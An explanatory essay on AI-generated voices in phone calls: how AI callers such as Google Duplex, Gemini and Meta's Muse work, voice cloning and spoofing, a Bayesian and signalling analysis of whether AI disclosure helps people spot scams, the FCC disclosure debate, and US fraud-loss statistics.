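# Disclosure of AI-generated voices in phone calls and suspicion of unsolicited callers

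## How AI voices are used in phone calls

An AI voice is speech that software produces. Companies use AI voices to call customers, digital assistants use them to call shops for a user, and fraudsters use them to pose as relatives or bank staff. Governments have responded with rules on consent, AI disclosure (telling the person called that the voice or caller is an AI), and robocalls (calls made with an automatic dialling system or with an artificial or prerecorded voice).

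*Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes a sample call from a Google demonstration in June 2018 that begins, "Hi, I'm calling to make a reservation. I'm Google's automated booking service". Staff at a small restaurant who get such a call from an unfamiliar number have to judge whether the caller is a person or a machine, and whether the call is honest, meaning that Google really placed it and somebody really wants a table. From this introduction, staff learn that the caller is a machine, but they get much less evidence that the call is honest, because anybody can claim to be calling from Google.

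Whether a caller is a person or a machine is independent of whether the call is honest. A dental clinic's software makes an honest call when it reminds a patient of an appointment. A man who falsely claims to work in a bank's fraud department and asks for the code on a customer's phone is committing voice phishing, which is phone fraud in which the caller poses as someone trusted in order to get money or information. Software can commit the same fraud with the same script. A pollster who calls at dinner time to ask about an election may be unwelcome, but is human and honest.

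Even a truthful AI disclosure addresses only part of the problem, because the person called also needs to know who is responsible for the call. Caller identification provides this through a statement or signal.

### Kinds of automated call

Recorded messages came first. A machine dials a number and plays the same recording to everyone, regardless of what the person who answers says. Keypad menus then gave that person a crude way to reply by pressing a number. Most people know these menus from inbound calls, which customers place to a company, but outbound calls, which the company places, use them too. Next came text-to-speech messages, in which software reads a written text aloud. Each call can include a different name, date or sum of money, but the message still doesn't respond to what the person says.

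An AI caller is a system that automatically places or holds phone conversations using speech recognition, a language model and an AI voice. At the World Altair Computer Convention in March 1976, a speaker proposed a similar system, in which a microcomputer would dial numbers in sequence, play a taped message, and use speech recognition to choose what to play next. The proposal was poorly received, and critics warned of a public uproar over privacy. Software could not understand speech well enough to book a haircut by phone until about four decades later.

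Calls that companies place using AI voices count as robocalls, and US federal law requires companies to get the recipient's consent before making most of them.

### One turn of a conversation

When an AI caller asks a restaurant for a table at 7:00 and the host offers 7:30 instead, speech recognition software first turns the host's reply into text. The Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that people talk faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine. This and the noise on phone lines make the software get more words wrong.

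A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, then writes a reply based on the host's words, the earlier conversation and the user's instructions. It needs the earlier conversation because a phrase like "Ok for 4" can mean four o'clock or four guests. If the instructions allow a later table, it writes a reply accepting the offer. Speech synthesis software reads the reply aloud, and the system goes back to listening.

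In 2018 Google used a recurrent neural network, an older kind of model, for the middle step. It trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each task, so the system could book a haircut but not hold a general conversation. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), Google was using a language model on live calls by 2022, while other software tracked the progress of the conversation. The current system can work from a written description of the job. Faisal reports in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026) that all of it now runs on Google's Gemini 4 models.

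Some newer AI callers use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in the host's voice and produces a spoken reply without using text in between. This avoids two hand-overs between models and keeps the tone of voice, which a transcript loses.

Hand-overs between programs matter because they take time, and delay used to reveal that a caller was a machine. Someone who says "hello?" expects an answer at once, but a chain of programs, each waiting for the one before, left a gap that no person would leave. Duplex shortened this gap by switching to faster, less reliable models after a simple remark. In extreme cases it did not wait for the neural network at all and gave a quick, somewhat hesitant approximation, which brought the delay below a tenth of a second. Leviathan and Matias also found that a longer delay could make the conversation feel more natural after a really complex sentence.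 The "hmm"s and "uh"s for which Duplex became notorious also filled the time while the system was still working.

Speech synthesis has since become fast enough that this sort of improvisation matters less. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the time that speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba take to produce their first audio. The fastest took 97 milliseconds when handling one request at a time and 299 milliseconds when handling six. A slower design in the same family took 150 and 523 milliseconds, and people notice a pause of half a second. These times were measured on the developers' own equipment and exclude the delays added by speech recognition and the language model.

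Automated callers could also be recognised by how they handled interruptions. A recording keeps talking when someone objects, and a system that waits for silence has to guess whether the host has finished speaking or is looking in the diary. A second voice may belong to a customer at the counter. Google now runs specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini so that its AI caller can stop talking when somebody else speaks. GeekRadar points out that Google has given no success rate for noisy restaurants, so it is hard to know how well this works on a bad line. Still, replying promptly and handling interruptions well are no longer much of a sign that a caller is human, and researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether listeners can tell in some other way.

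### Voice cloning and spoofing

An AI voice need not resemble anyone in particular, but voice cloning generates speech that imitates a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Speech software once needed long recordings of a speaker for this. Current models have been trained on so many voices that they can reproduce what is distinctive about a new one from a short sample. The Qwen Team trained its models on more than five million hours of speech, and they can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, which is shorter than most voicemail greetings. The models can also make the cloned voice speak a language that isn't in the sample.

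The Qwen Team released the models under a licence that lets anyone download and use them, so no company checks whether the owner of a cloned voice agreed. Benchmarks for such models mostly measure word errors and similarity to the voice sample, not whether a clone would fool the speaker's mother over the phone. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that VoxMel, a speech model from November 2026 that also clones voices, may enable impersonation and attacks on systems that verify people by voice.

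A phone call can involve voice cloning, an AI caller, or both. A fraudster can type the sentences that a cloned voice speaks, with no language model involved, and an honest AI caller can use a stock voice.

Spoofing makes a false number appear on the phone of the person called, and it works with any voice, human or not. A bank's real number may show on the screen while the call comes from somewhere else. A fraudster who combines spoofing with a cloned voice can fake both the number and the sound by which people recognise a caller they know. Phone companies have built authentication systems against spoofing, but these check only the number.

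### Google Duplex

Much of the argument about AI disclosure on the phone goes back to 8 May 2018. At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, the company's new calling system, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The audience cheered, but the people who had answered the phone did not seem to know they were talking to a machine. An Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal raised the questions of whether it was fair, or even legal, to trick people this way, and what would happen once scammers had the same technology.

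*Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who objected that Duplex had not disclosed that it was a bot and that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" "to deceive the human on the other end". On the day of the demonstration, Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency was a key part of the service and that Google would experiment with the right approach, which committed the company to very little. Two days later, Google went further, saying it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and calling the recordings an early technology demo.

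Google kept the promise in the version of Duplex it showed reporters that June, which opened by identifying itself as automated and mentioning that it recorded the call. Duplex still said "um", and Scott Huffman, who ran engineering for Google's assistant, defended this with a recording of an early prototype, in which a stilted male voice filled an awkward silence with a misplaced "Hello". He said people hung up on the prototype, and that the success rate rose with each step towards a more natural sound.

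Google accepted one of Tufekci's complaints and rejected the other, which seems reasonable. An "um" is unlikely to deceive someone who has just heard the voice say it is automated, though it might well deceive someone who missed the first sentence or took over the phone partway through the call.

The demonstration also showed how people can act on a disclosure. An Associated Press reporter, playing a restaurant employee, objected to the recording. Duplex replied that someone would call back on an unrecorded line, and within minutes a human operator called, finished the booking and promised that the restaurant would get no more Duplex calls. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said it would be great if this became the norm.

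Human operators played a larger part in Duplex than the recordings had suggested. Duplex completed about four in five of its tasks alone, and it could recognise when a task was beyond its abilities and signal for an operator to take over. The caller may therefore change from an AI to a person partway through a call.

### Who uses AI callers in 2026

Organisations use AI callers for sales, debt collection, health reminders, surveys and political campaigns. Recorded robocalls did the same jobs for decades, but an AI caller can also answer questions and respond to objections. An organisation can run many AI callers at once without hiring anybody.

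Assistants that call businesses for individual users are newer. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reported that Google added one to its search engine in 2025, and that each call began with an announcement that it came from an automated Google system on behalf of a user. That November, Google extended the service to shopping. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) described a "Let Google Call" button that has Duplex call nearby shops about stock, prices and special offers. The user then gets a summary by text or email. Google tells businesses that it records these calls, avoids late nights and early mornings, and will stop calling if the person who answers says something like "Please stop calling my business".

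In November 2026 Google put Duplex into Gemini Tasks, the part of its Gemini assistant that runs errands. GeekRadar describes narrow limits on what Gemini can do in these calls. Before the call starts, the user sees the number and the information that Gemini will share, and can say which alternatives are acceptable. The business hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. Gemini cannot pay or give out a card number, and if the business asks for something outside the plan, it ends the call and reports back to the user.

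Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, also calls US businesses, and some hung up when they realised they were talking to an AI, according to Daniel Sims in TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Meta responded by having people make some of the calls. Siegler (2026), in *Meta Muse is People*, quotes a Reuters story on the test, in which human contractors "quietly" handled calls that users had given to Muse.

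*爆火的Muse，居然让真人代AI打电话？*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a Meta test in which people made some of the calls that users had asked its AI, Muse, to make. One Meta employee had asked Muse to call an insurer, which repeatedly hung up on hearing that the caller was an AI. A Meta vice president said that human callers had raised the success rate to between 95 and 98 percent in some tests, but gave no matching figure for the AI, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some of the employees in the test learned only after the call that a person had made it. Meta then withdrew the feature, and the vice president conceded that starting without adequate disclosure had been a mistake. This reversed the usual concern about disclosure, because the business heard a real person while the user wrongly believed that an AI was making the call.

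Google's assistant may soon call individuals as well as businesses. In October 2026, *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) reported signs that Gemini could gain the ability to call a user's friends and family to pass on news, or to ask a question and relay the answer. A restaurant loses little by accepting a false booking from an AI caller. A mother who hears an AI voice say it is calling for her son has more at stake, and she would have to decide on the spot whether he had asked it to call.

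## What a called person can infer about an unknown caller

A mother who gets such a call has little to go on except the voice, the number on her screen and what the caller chooses to tell her. The standard way to reason from such clues is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. To use it, she needs to know how often dishonest callers produce each clue and how often honest callers do.

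### One hundred unknown calls

In an invented example, 20 of 100 calls from unknown numbers are scams and 80 are honest. Six of the scammers use an AI voice, and so do 8 of the honest callers. Before the caller speaks, the person who picks up can put the chance of a scam at 20%. If they hear an AI voice, the call is one of 14, of which 6 are scams, so the chance rises to about 43%. If they hear a human voice, the call is one of 86, of which 14 are scams, so the chance falls to about 16%.

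Written as a formula, the calculation for the AI voice is:

P(scam | AI voice) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43

Here 0.30 is the share of scammers who use an AI voice, and 0.10 is the share of honest callers who do. Hearing an AI voice raises the chance of a scam only because scammers are three times as likely to use one. If honest companies adopted AI voices until 24 of the 80 honest calls used one, the share would be 30% in both groups. Scammers would then make 6 of the 30 calls with AI voices, and the chance of a scam would be back at 20%. If even more honest calls used AI voices, hearing one would be mildly reassuring.

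In the example, 43% of the calls with AI voices are scams, so most of them are honest, and most of the scammers are human. Someone who hangs up on every AI voice and trusts every human one misses 8 honest calls and is still exposed to 14 of the 20 scams, even if they can always tell AI voices from human ones.

### Adding a duty to disclose

An AI disclosure helps listeners who can't tell an AI voice from a human one. Suppose that 20 of 100 unknown calls are scams, 8 are honest calls made with AI voices, and the law requires AI callers to disclose. If all the honest AI callers obey and no scammer does, a call that opens with a disclosure is certainly honest. The other 92 calls include all 20 scams, so the chance that one of them is a scam rises only slightly, from 20% to about 22%.

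A listener who can recognise an AI voice gains more from the disclosure duty. Because every honest AI caller now discloses, all 6 undisclosed AI calls are scams, compared with 6 of 14 without the duty.

Scammers have a reason to spoil this, because if people trust disclosed calls completely, a scammer who discloses gets that trust too.

| AI scammers who disclose | Scams among disclosed calls | Scams among undisclosed calls |
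|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 (0%) | 20 of 92 (22%) |
| 2 of 6 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| 3 of 6 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 17 of 89 (19%) |
| 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |

When two of the six scammers disclose, the disclosure carries no information about honesty. A scammer who cares only about seeming honest gains by disclosing if fewer than two others do, but a third would lose by disclosing. Once three disclose, honest callers who obey the law look more suspicious than callers who don't disclose.

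Honest callers can also work out how likely a disclosed call is to be a scam. Suppose 8 honest callers and 3 scammers each make one call and disclose that the voice is AI-generated, so 3 of the 11 disclosed calls are scams. If 4 of the honest callers stop disclosing, the share rises to 3 in 7, which gives the other 4 even more reason to stop.

How many scammers would disclose that a voice is AI-generated probably depends on the scam. A fraudster impersonating someone's grandson with a cloned voice can hardly open by disclosing it. But a fraudster imitating a bank's automated fraud line can disclose it without exposing the scam, and doing so may make the call more convincing.

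### When hanging up is rational

Whether to hang up also depends on the possible gains and losses. Suppose an honest call is worth $10 on average, a successful scam costs the person $5,000, and a scammer who gets a conversation succeeds 1% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that the call is a scam, staying on the line has an expected gain of 0.8 × $10 = $8 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $10. Hanging up is therefore the better choice, even though the call is probably honest and a scam would almost certainly fail.

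With these stakes, staying on the line is worthwhile only when the chance of a scam is below one in six, or about 17%. In the example, the chance is 16% for human voices, just under the threshold, and 43% for AI voices, far above it. Disclosure helps only if it brings the chance below the threshold for some calls. If no scammer discloses, people should stay for the disclosed calls and hang up on the rest, which saves 8 honest calls. If 3 scammers disclose, the chance is 27% for disclosed calls and 19% for the rest, so people should hang up on both, as they should have without disclosure.

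The answer depends on the invented numbers. Someone whom scammers would fool only once in 200 conversations faces an expected loss of $5 and should stay on the line. So should someone waiting for a hospital to ring, who values an honest call at $100. But losing $5,000 may hurt a person more than 500 times as much as losing $10, which favours hanging up. The 1% chance of being fooled is the hardest figure to judge, because people who are fooled don't expect to be, and a cloned voice presumably raises it.

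The person can also hang up and call back on a number they already have, such as the one printed on a bank card. Suppose the trouble of doing this costs the equivalent of $3. The person bears that cost either way, gains $10 in the 80% of cases where the call was honest, and loses almost nothing to scammers. The expected result is $8 − $3 = $5, better than the $2 loss from staying on the line or the $0 from hanging up for good. Calling back requires a known number, so it is little help with calls from a pollster or a shop that the person has never dealt with.

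### Cheap talk and costly signals

A caller can say "I'm an automated assistant calling for your bank" as easily when it is false as when it is true. Economists call this sort of message cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver responds with an action that affects both. In the model, when both reason well, the sender reports only a range within which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

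An invented sales call shows why the message is vague. A seller knows that a new phone plan would save a customer somewhere between $0 and $100 a year, with every amount equally likely. He wants her to expect $10 more than the truth. Overshooting that target is as bad for him as undershooting it by the same amount, because disappointed customers cancel. If he names an exact figure, she will suspect him of adding $10 and subtract it, so he will add more, and she will end up learning nothing from exact figures. But she can believe him if he says only whether the saving is above or below $30. If he says below, she expects $15 on average, and if he says above, $65. When the true saving is exactly $30, he would like her to expect $40, which is equally far from both. For any other amount, he does better by telling the truth.

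A scammer wants the person to believe whatever gets the money, whether or not it is true. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state that when the sender's and receiver's interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) is worth more to them than "babbling", where the message has no connection with the truth. The person who answers the phone doesn't know whether the caller is her bank, which broadly wants what she wants, or a scammer, who wants the opposite, and both can say the same sentence.

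A message can be more credible if it is costly to send, provided that it costs more for people who would be misrepresenting themselves. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this for employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. In its example, weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2. Education doesn't increase output, but each unit costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting the education, which is less than the 1 they would earn without it. A strong worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only strong workers therefore get the education, so the employer is right to believe that educated workers are more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the groups this way. If education cost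 both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

An AI disclosure fails Spence's condition that a signal be harder for a dishonest sender to give than for an honest one, because a fraudster posing as a bank can make it as easily as a real bank can. Inviting the customer to hang up and call the number on her card comes much closer to meeting the condition. If she does, a real bank uses a few more minutes of staff time, but a fraudster's scam fails. A fraudster can still make the invitation and hope she stays on the line, so she has to make the call to check.

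Spence also distinguished signals, which a person can alter, from indices, such as age, which a person can't. A familiar voice used to be close to an index, because few people could convincingly imitate the listener's daughter. Voice cloning lets a caller choose a voice, as spoofing lets them choose the number on the screen. People who learned over a lifetime to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity can no longer rely on it alone.

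Reputation can stand in for a costly signal. Spence left it out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. A bank that phones the same customers for years has a reputation to protect, and so a reason to be truthful in each call. A fraudster who spoofs the bank's number benefits from that reputation without having one of their own to lose.

In Spence's example, when half of the workers belong to each group, both groups would be better off if nobody signalled and everyone earned the average wage of 1.5. An expensive proof of legitimacy for callers could be similarly wasteful if honest companies spend more on it than people save by avoiding scams.

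### What people infer from a missing label

A disclosure rule also affects how people hear calls that carry no disclosure. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar effect in news headlines. If fact-checkers attach warnings to some false stories, readers may conclude that a story without a warning has been checked and found true. The paper shows with Bayes' rule that this can be rational, because a reader who thinks fact-checkers may have checked a story should believe it a little more when no warning appears.

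In one of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, and some participants saw half of the false ones marked as disputed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of marked false stories from 0.220 to 0.187 and raised that of unmarked false stories to 0.229. The rise is small, but it is a little over a quarter of the drop. About a fifth of the participants who were asked thought that an unmarked story had passed a check.

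The other experiment used a bold "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would share each story. Stamps cut sharing of the stamped stories from 29.8% to 16.1% and raised sharing of unstamped false stories to 36.2%. Pennycook and colleagues had told these participants that unstamped stories might be unchecked. When they also stamped true stories "TRUE", so that any unstamped story had to be unchecked, the increase became a slight decrease.

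Unlike a fact-check, an AI label identifies only how content was made. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested such labels on 1,354 people, using news posts whose pictures were either AI-generated or human-made and whose claims were either true or false. Participants treated a label about the picture as evidence about the claim. Labels made them less likely to believe false claims with AI pictures, as intended, but also less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures.

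If honest AI callers obey a duty to disclose and scammers don't, a caller who discloses nothing is more likely to be human but also slightly more likely to be a scammer. In the invented phone calls, 86 of the 100 callers are human. Once the 8 honest AI callers disclose, 86 of the remaining 92 are human, but the chance of a scam among those 92 is 22%, up from 20%, because the duty has removed honest calls from the group. Warnings on headlines have the opposite effect because they remove false stories. Someone who relaxes because a caller hasn't mentioned AI is therefore making a mistake that the headline readers were not making. No one in these experiments was on the phone, where people have seconds to decide and no other callers to compare, so the size of the effect on calls is a guess.

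Knowing that AI might be involved can change how people judge a label. The 2026 paper *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only among participants who believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. Anyone who answers unknown numbers now faces a similar mix of human and AI voices.

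### The objection that only honest callers disclose

In August 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that writes the rules on robocalls, proposed requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) also proposed that callers disclose their use of AI when asking for consent. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2024), two associations of communications firms, objected, pointing out that callers using an artificial voice must already identify themselves at the start of a call. Because honest callers do so and fraudsters with cloned voices won't, the associations considered the proposal "useless to curb illegal activities".

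Other critics worried about the effect on callers who obeyed. AAPC (2024), the association of American political consultants, complained that an opening disclaimer takes up valuable time and weakens the message. America's Credit Unions' *Requiring additional consent for AI calls will cause confusion* predicted that people would hesitate over a separate request for consent to AI calls and "may reflexively reject" it. The 27% and 19% in the invented example illustrate one way this could happen.

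The objection is largely right about fraud. A duty to disclose doesn't prevent any of the 20 scams in the example, and scammers can copy any reassurance it creates. But preventing fraud isn't the only reason to require disclosure.

Consumer Reports, which sent the FCC a petition from more than 50,000 people, argued that those who stay on the line after a disclosure know they aren't dealing with a human and are less likely to be confused. Disclosure has this benefit even if every caller is honest. A person can be happy to hear from a lender and still want to discuss a missed payment with a human being. Staying on the line after hearing who is calling therefore doesn't necessarily mean accepting the artificial voice, though INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance had said that it presumably does. In its first filing, the National Consumer Law Center (2024) cited a 2023 survey of debt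 collection agencies. Only 11% were already using AI or machine learning, but 53% of those using or planning to use it wanted it as a "virtual negotiator". A debtor who thinks a sympathetic person is bending the rules for her may agree to payments she would refuse if she knew she was talking to a machine.

Consumer groups also wanted the rule as a basis for enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center proposed that consent to AI calls should cover only calls that open with a disclosure, so a company that left it out would be calling without consent. This adds little against outright scammers, who already call without consent and are hard for investigators to find. It matters more for debt collectors and telemarketers that have permission to call but would rather people didn't notice the voice was a machine. Fines mainly deter companies that can be identified, and most of those are not committing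 fraud. Still, the argument that criminals ignore rules applies equally to the consent requirement, and USTelecom, an association of phone companies, had welcomed the FCC's February 2024 decision to apply that requirement to AI voices. It said in its *Statement on FCC AI Robocalls Ruling* that the decision would ensure that those using AI to get round the law "will be held accountable". By October, USTelecom was predicting that bad actors would ignore new consent rules, according to Communications Daily's *Industry and Consumer Groups at Odds* (2024).

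The remaining argument for disclosure is that people are owed the truth about what they are talking to. In a second filing that November, the National Consumer Law Center (2024) quoted a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people should be aware of their interactions with AI systems. This is close to Tufekci's complaint about Duplex. Scam rates can't refute the principle, but it doesn't show that disclosure protects anyone. Someone who accepts it should want disclosure even at the tipping point, where the called person can't infer anything about the caller's honesty from it.

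The National Consumer Law Center wanted disclosure for calls in which the AI holds a conversation, and specific consent for calls in the voice of a particular person. It wanted to exempt simple notices in a generic voice, such as a reminder that a prescription is ready, because it makes no difference to the patient whether a person recorded the words or software generated them. Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024) reported that USTelecom agreed with the principle of regulating calls by their risk of harm or confusion but opposed a definition of AI-generated calls.

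The exemption seems sensible for the patient, but it makes scams harder for everyone else to identify. If 5 of the 8 honest AI calls in the example are reminders that need no disclosure, a listener who recognises an undisclosed AI voice can no longer conclude that the call is a scam, because 6 of the 11 undisclosed AI calls are scams and the other 5 are from the pharmacy.

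## What complaint, loss and call-volume figures show

In the invented example, 20 of 100 unknown calls are scams, 6 of the 20 scammers use an AI voice, and a successful scam costs its victim $5,000. Official figures help a good deal in estimating the loss per victim, a little in estimating the share of calls that are scams, and hardly at all in estimating the share of scammers who use an AI voice. Most of these figures come from complaints, and people complain only if they realise they have encountered a fraud, know where to report it and think it worth the trouble.

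### Reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies, companies and consumer groups. In March 2026 it gave Congress its 2025 totals in the testimony *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency received 3 million fraud reports, up from 2.6 million in 2024, and reported losses rose from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion.

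Some of that rise may not reflect more fraud. The FTC's newsletter, *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), says the agency added 70 data sources during the year, which would raise the count even if fraud had not increased. Consumer watchdogs also told The Spokesman-Review that victims have become more willing to report. However, the FTC took no reports during the 2025 government shutdown, which would have lowered the count.

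The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) covers scam reports that gave a contact method and included a loss. Phone calls started 11% of these scams, compared with 31% for websites and apps, 28% for social media, 10% for email and 7% for texts.

*Americans lost $2.1 billion to social media scams last year* (Munis, 2026) reports that people lost a combined $2.3 billion to scams that began with calls, emails or texts. Calls must account for between about $0.7 billion and $2.1 billion of that, because people lost less to email scams and text scams each than the $794 million they lost on Facebook, and less to phone scams than the $2.1 billion they lost on social media.

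Even the top of that range could be too low. The five contact methods account for only about $5.5 billion of the $15.9 billion, and the rest comes from reports that gave no contact method or a different one. The FTC also sorts scams by how they began, so if a fake bank text leads a customer to call a fraudster and she loses her savings on that call, the scam counts as a text.

Social media was the costliest starting point for scams in every age group under 80. For people aged 80 and over, the phone was both the costliest and the most common starting point. Victims also lose more when a scam starts by phone. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* puts the 2024 median loss for people aged 60 and over at $2,210 for scams that began with a call and $650 for those that began on social media.

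Impostor scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be someone else, seem to be the fraud category closest to voice phishing. The FTC received more than a million reports of them in 2025, nearly a third of all fraud reports, with losses of $3.5 billion. That total covers every channel, so quoting it as the cost of phone fraud overstates the cost. For example, reports of government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to messages about unpaid road tolls.

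### Typical and average losses

According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who reported an impostor scam had lost nothing, and the median loss among the others was $700. Dividing $3.5 billion by the roughly 200,000 people who lost money gives a much higher average, about $17,500, because a few victims lost very large sums. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) describes the same pattern among older people, with most reported losses under $1,000 and a small group accounting for 70% of the total.

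Two series on losses can appear to contradict each other when one reports a median and the other a total. The Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies, runs its own scam tracker, and BBB (2026) found that the median loss fell from $130 in 2024 to $93 in 2025. The FTC's total rose by more than a quarter. The FTC attributed part of that rise to a sharp increase in reports of losses of $100,000 or more, which hardly affect a median.

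The average loss is the better guide for someone deciding whether to stay on the line. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of a scam and a 1% chance that the scammer succeeds, a $700 loss gives an expected loss of $1.40, well below the $8 expected gain from the chance that the call is honest. A $17,500 loss gives an expected loss of $35, so staying on would make sense only if the chance of a scam were below about 5%, rather than the 17% in the original example.

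The $17,500 figure covers scams of every kind, and people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it than people who lose $50, so the figure may be too high for phone calls. But the advice would change only if it were several times too high.

### Fraud that nobody reports

In a 2021 study that the FTC cites, only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Reported losses are therefore too low by an unknown amount. People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020. The FTC estimates the true cost at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). The agency attributes the wide range to underreporting, which "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

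A rough estimate of total losses changes threefold depending on an untested assumption about what share of their losses a small number of people reported. Suppose this group accounts for $2.1 billion (70%) of the $3 billion in reported losses, and everyone else for $0.9 billion. If both groups reported only 4.8% of the money they lost, the true total would be about $62 billion. If the group with large losses reported everything and the others reported 4.8%, it would be about $21 billion.

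A larger total for fraud losses wouldn't necessarily mean more phone fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that investment scams, which often began with contact on social media, accounted for $1.06 billion of the $3 billion.

### The FBI's count of complaints involving AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) keeps a separate count. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. AARP's *New FBI Report* notes that these figures overlap with the FTC's, so the two totals should not be added together. The IC3 figures cover internet crime, so they leave out many scams that happen entirely by phone, but they include business losses, such as $3 billion from fraud involving compromised business email.

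The FBI and FTC figures differ widely even for the same age group. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI and $3 billion to the FTC. Victims with large losses may be more inclined to go to the police, which would explain some of the gap. There is no single count partly because federal work against scams is divided. GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) found that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, each largely on its own.

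In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints as AI-related, and it applied the label to 22,364 of them, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. This is the closest thing to an official US count of AI fraud, but the label covers any complaint that refers to AI. It therefore includes complaints about fake AI trading programs even when a person made the sales call, and leaves out complaints from people who never suspected that the voice on the phone was AI-generated.

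The label also covers fake profiles, generated emails and videos of celebrities, and the FBI does not separate out voices. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. Complaints of the kinds that often involve a phone call seldom mention AI:

| Type of complaint | All complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Confidence or romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
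| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |

The low shares at the bottom could mean that most fake officials and support agents are human, or that their victims couldn't tell. The FBI favours the second explanation for investment scams, concluding from total losses of more than $8 billion that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

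About 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over mention AI, compared with 2.4% of other complaints. Fraudsters may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

The only figure that comes close to measuring losses to voice cloning is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025. The FBI describes them as using cloned voices, but it is unclear from its wording whether the $5 million covers only complaints that mention AI. Even if every scam involved a clone, the total would be less than 1% of the losses labelled as AI-related and about 0.02% of all losses in the series. The true figure is surely higher, since most victims don't complain and many of those who do would go to the local police or the FTC. But it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to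 rival losses to investment fraud.

### Why victims can't supply the missing number

A woman who sends money to a caller posing as her grandson usually discovers the fraud when she reaches her real grandson, but she still doesn't know whether the voice was AI-generated. A stranger crying on a bad line can fool a worried grandparent. If she has read about voice cloning, she may well blame AI, particularly if the alternative is that she failed to recognise her own grandson. If the caller was human, her complaint would overstate the use of AI. The victim of a fake bank clerk is likely to miss an AI-generated voice, because she had no real clerk's voice to compare it with and no reason to suspect one.

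The forms do little to correct either mistake. The FTC's breakdown puts all phone calls in one category, whether the voice is human, recorded or AI. Adding a question about the voice would help only with recorded messages, which people can recognise. Investigators could learn more by seizing a fraudster's software or analysing a recording of the call, but few victims record their calls.

Any larger or clearer figure has to be built on these same complaints. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplied the FBI's losses by about seven to allow for underreporting, and put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This does not correct for complaints that wrongly mention AI or fail to mention it. The federation also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the other losses, but the FBI applied its AI label to complaints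 already in the total.

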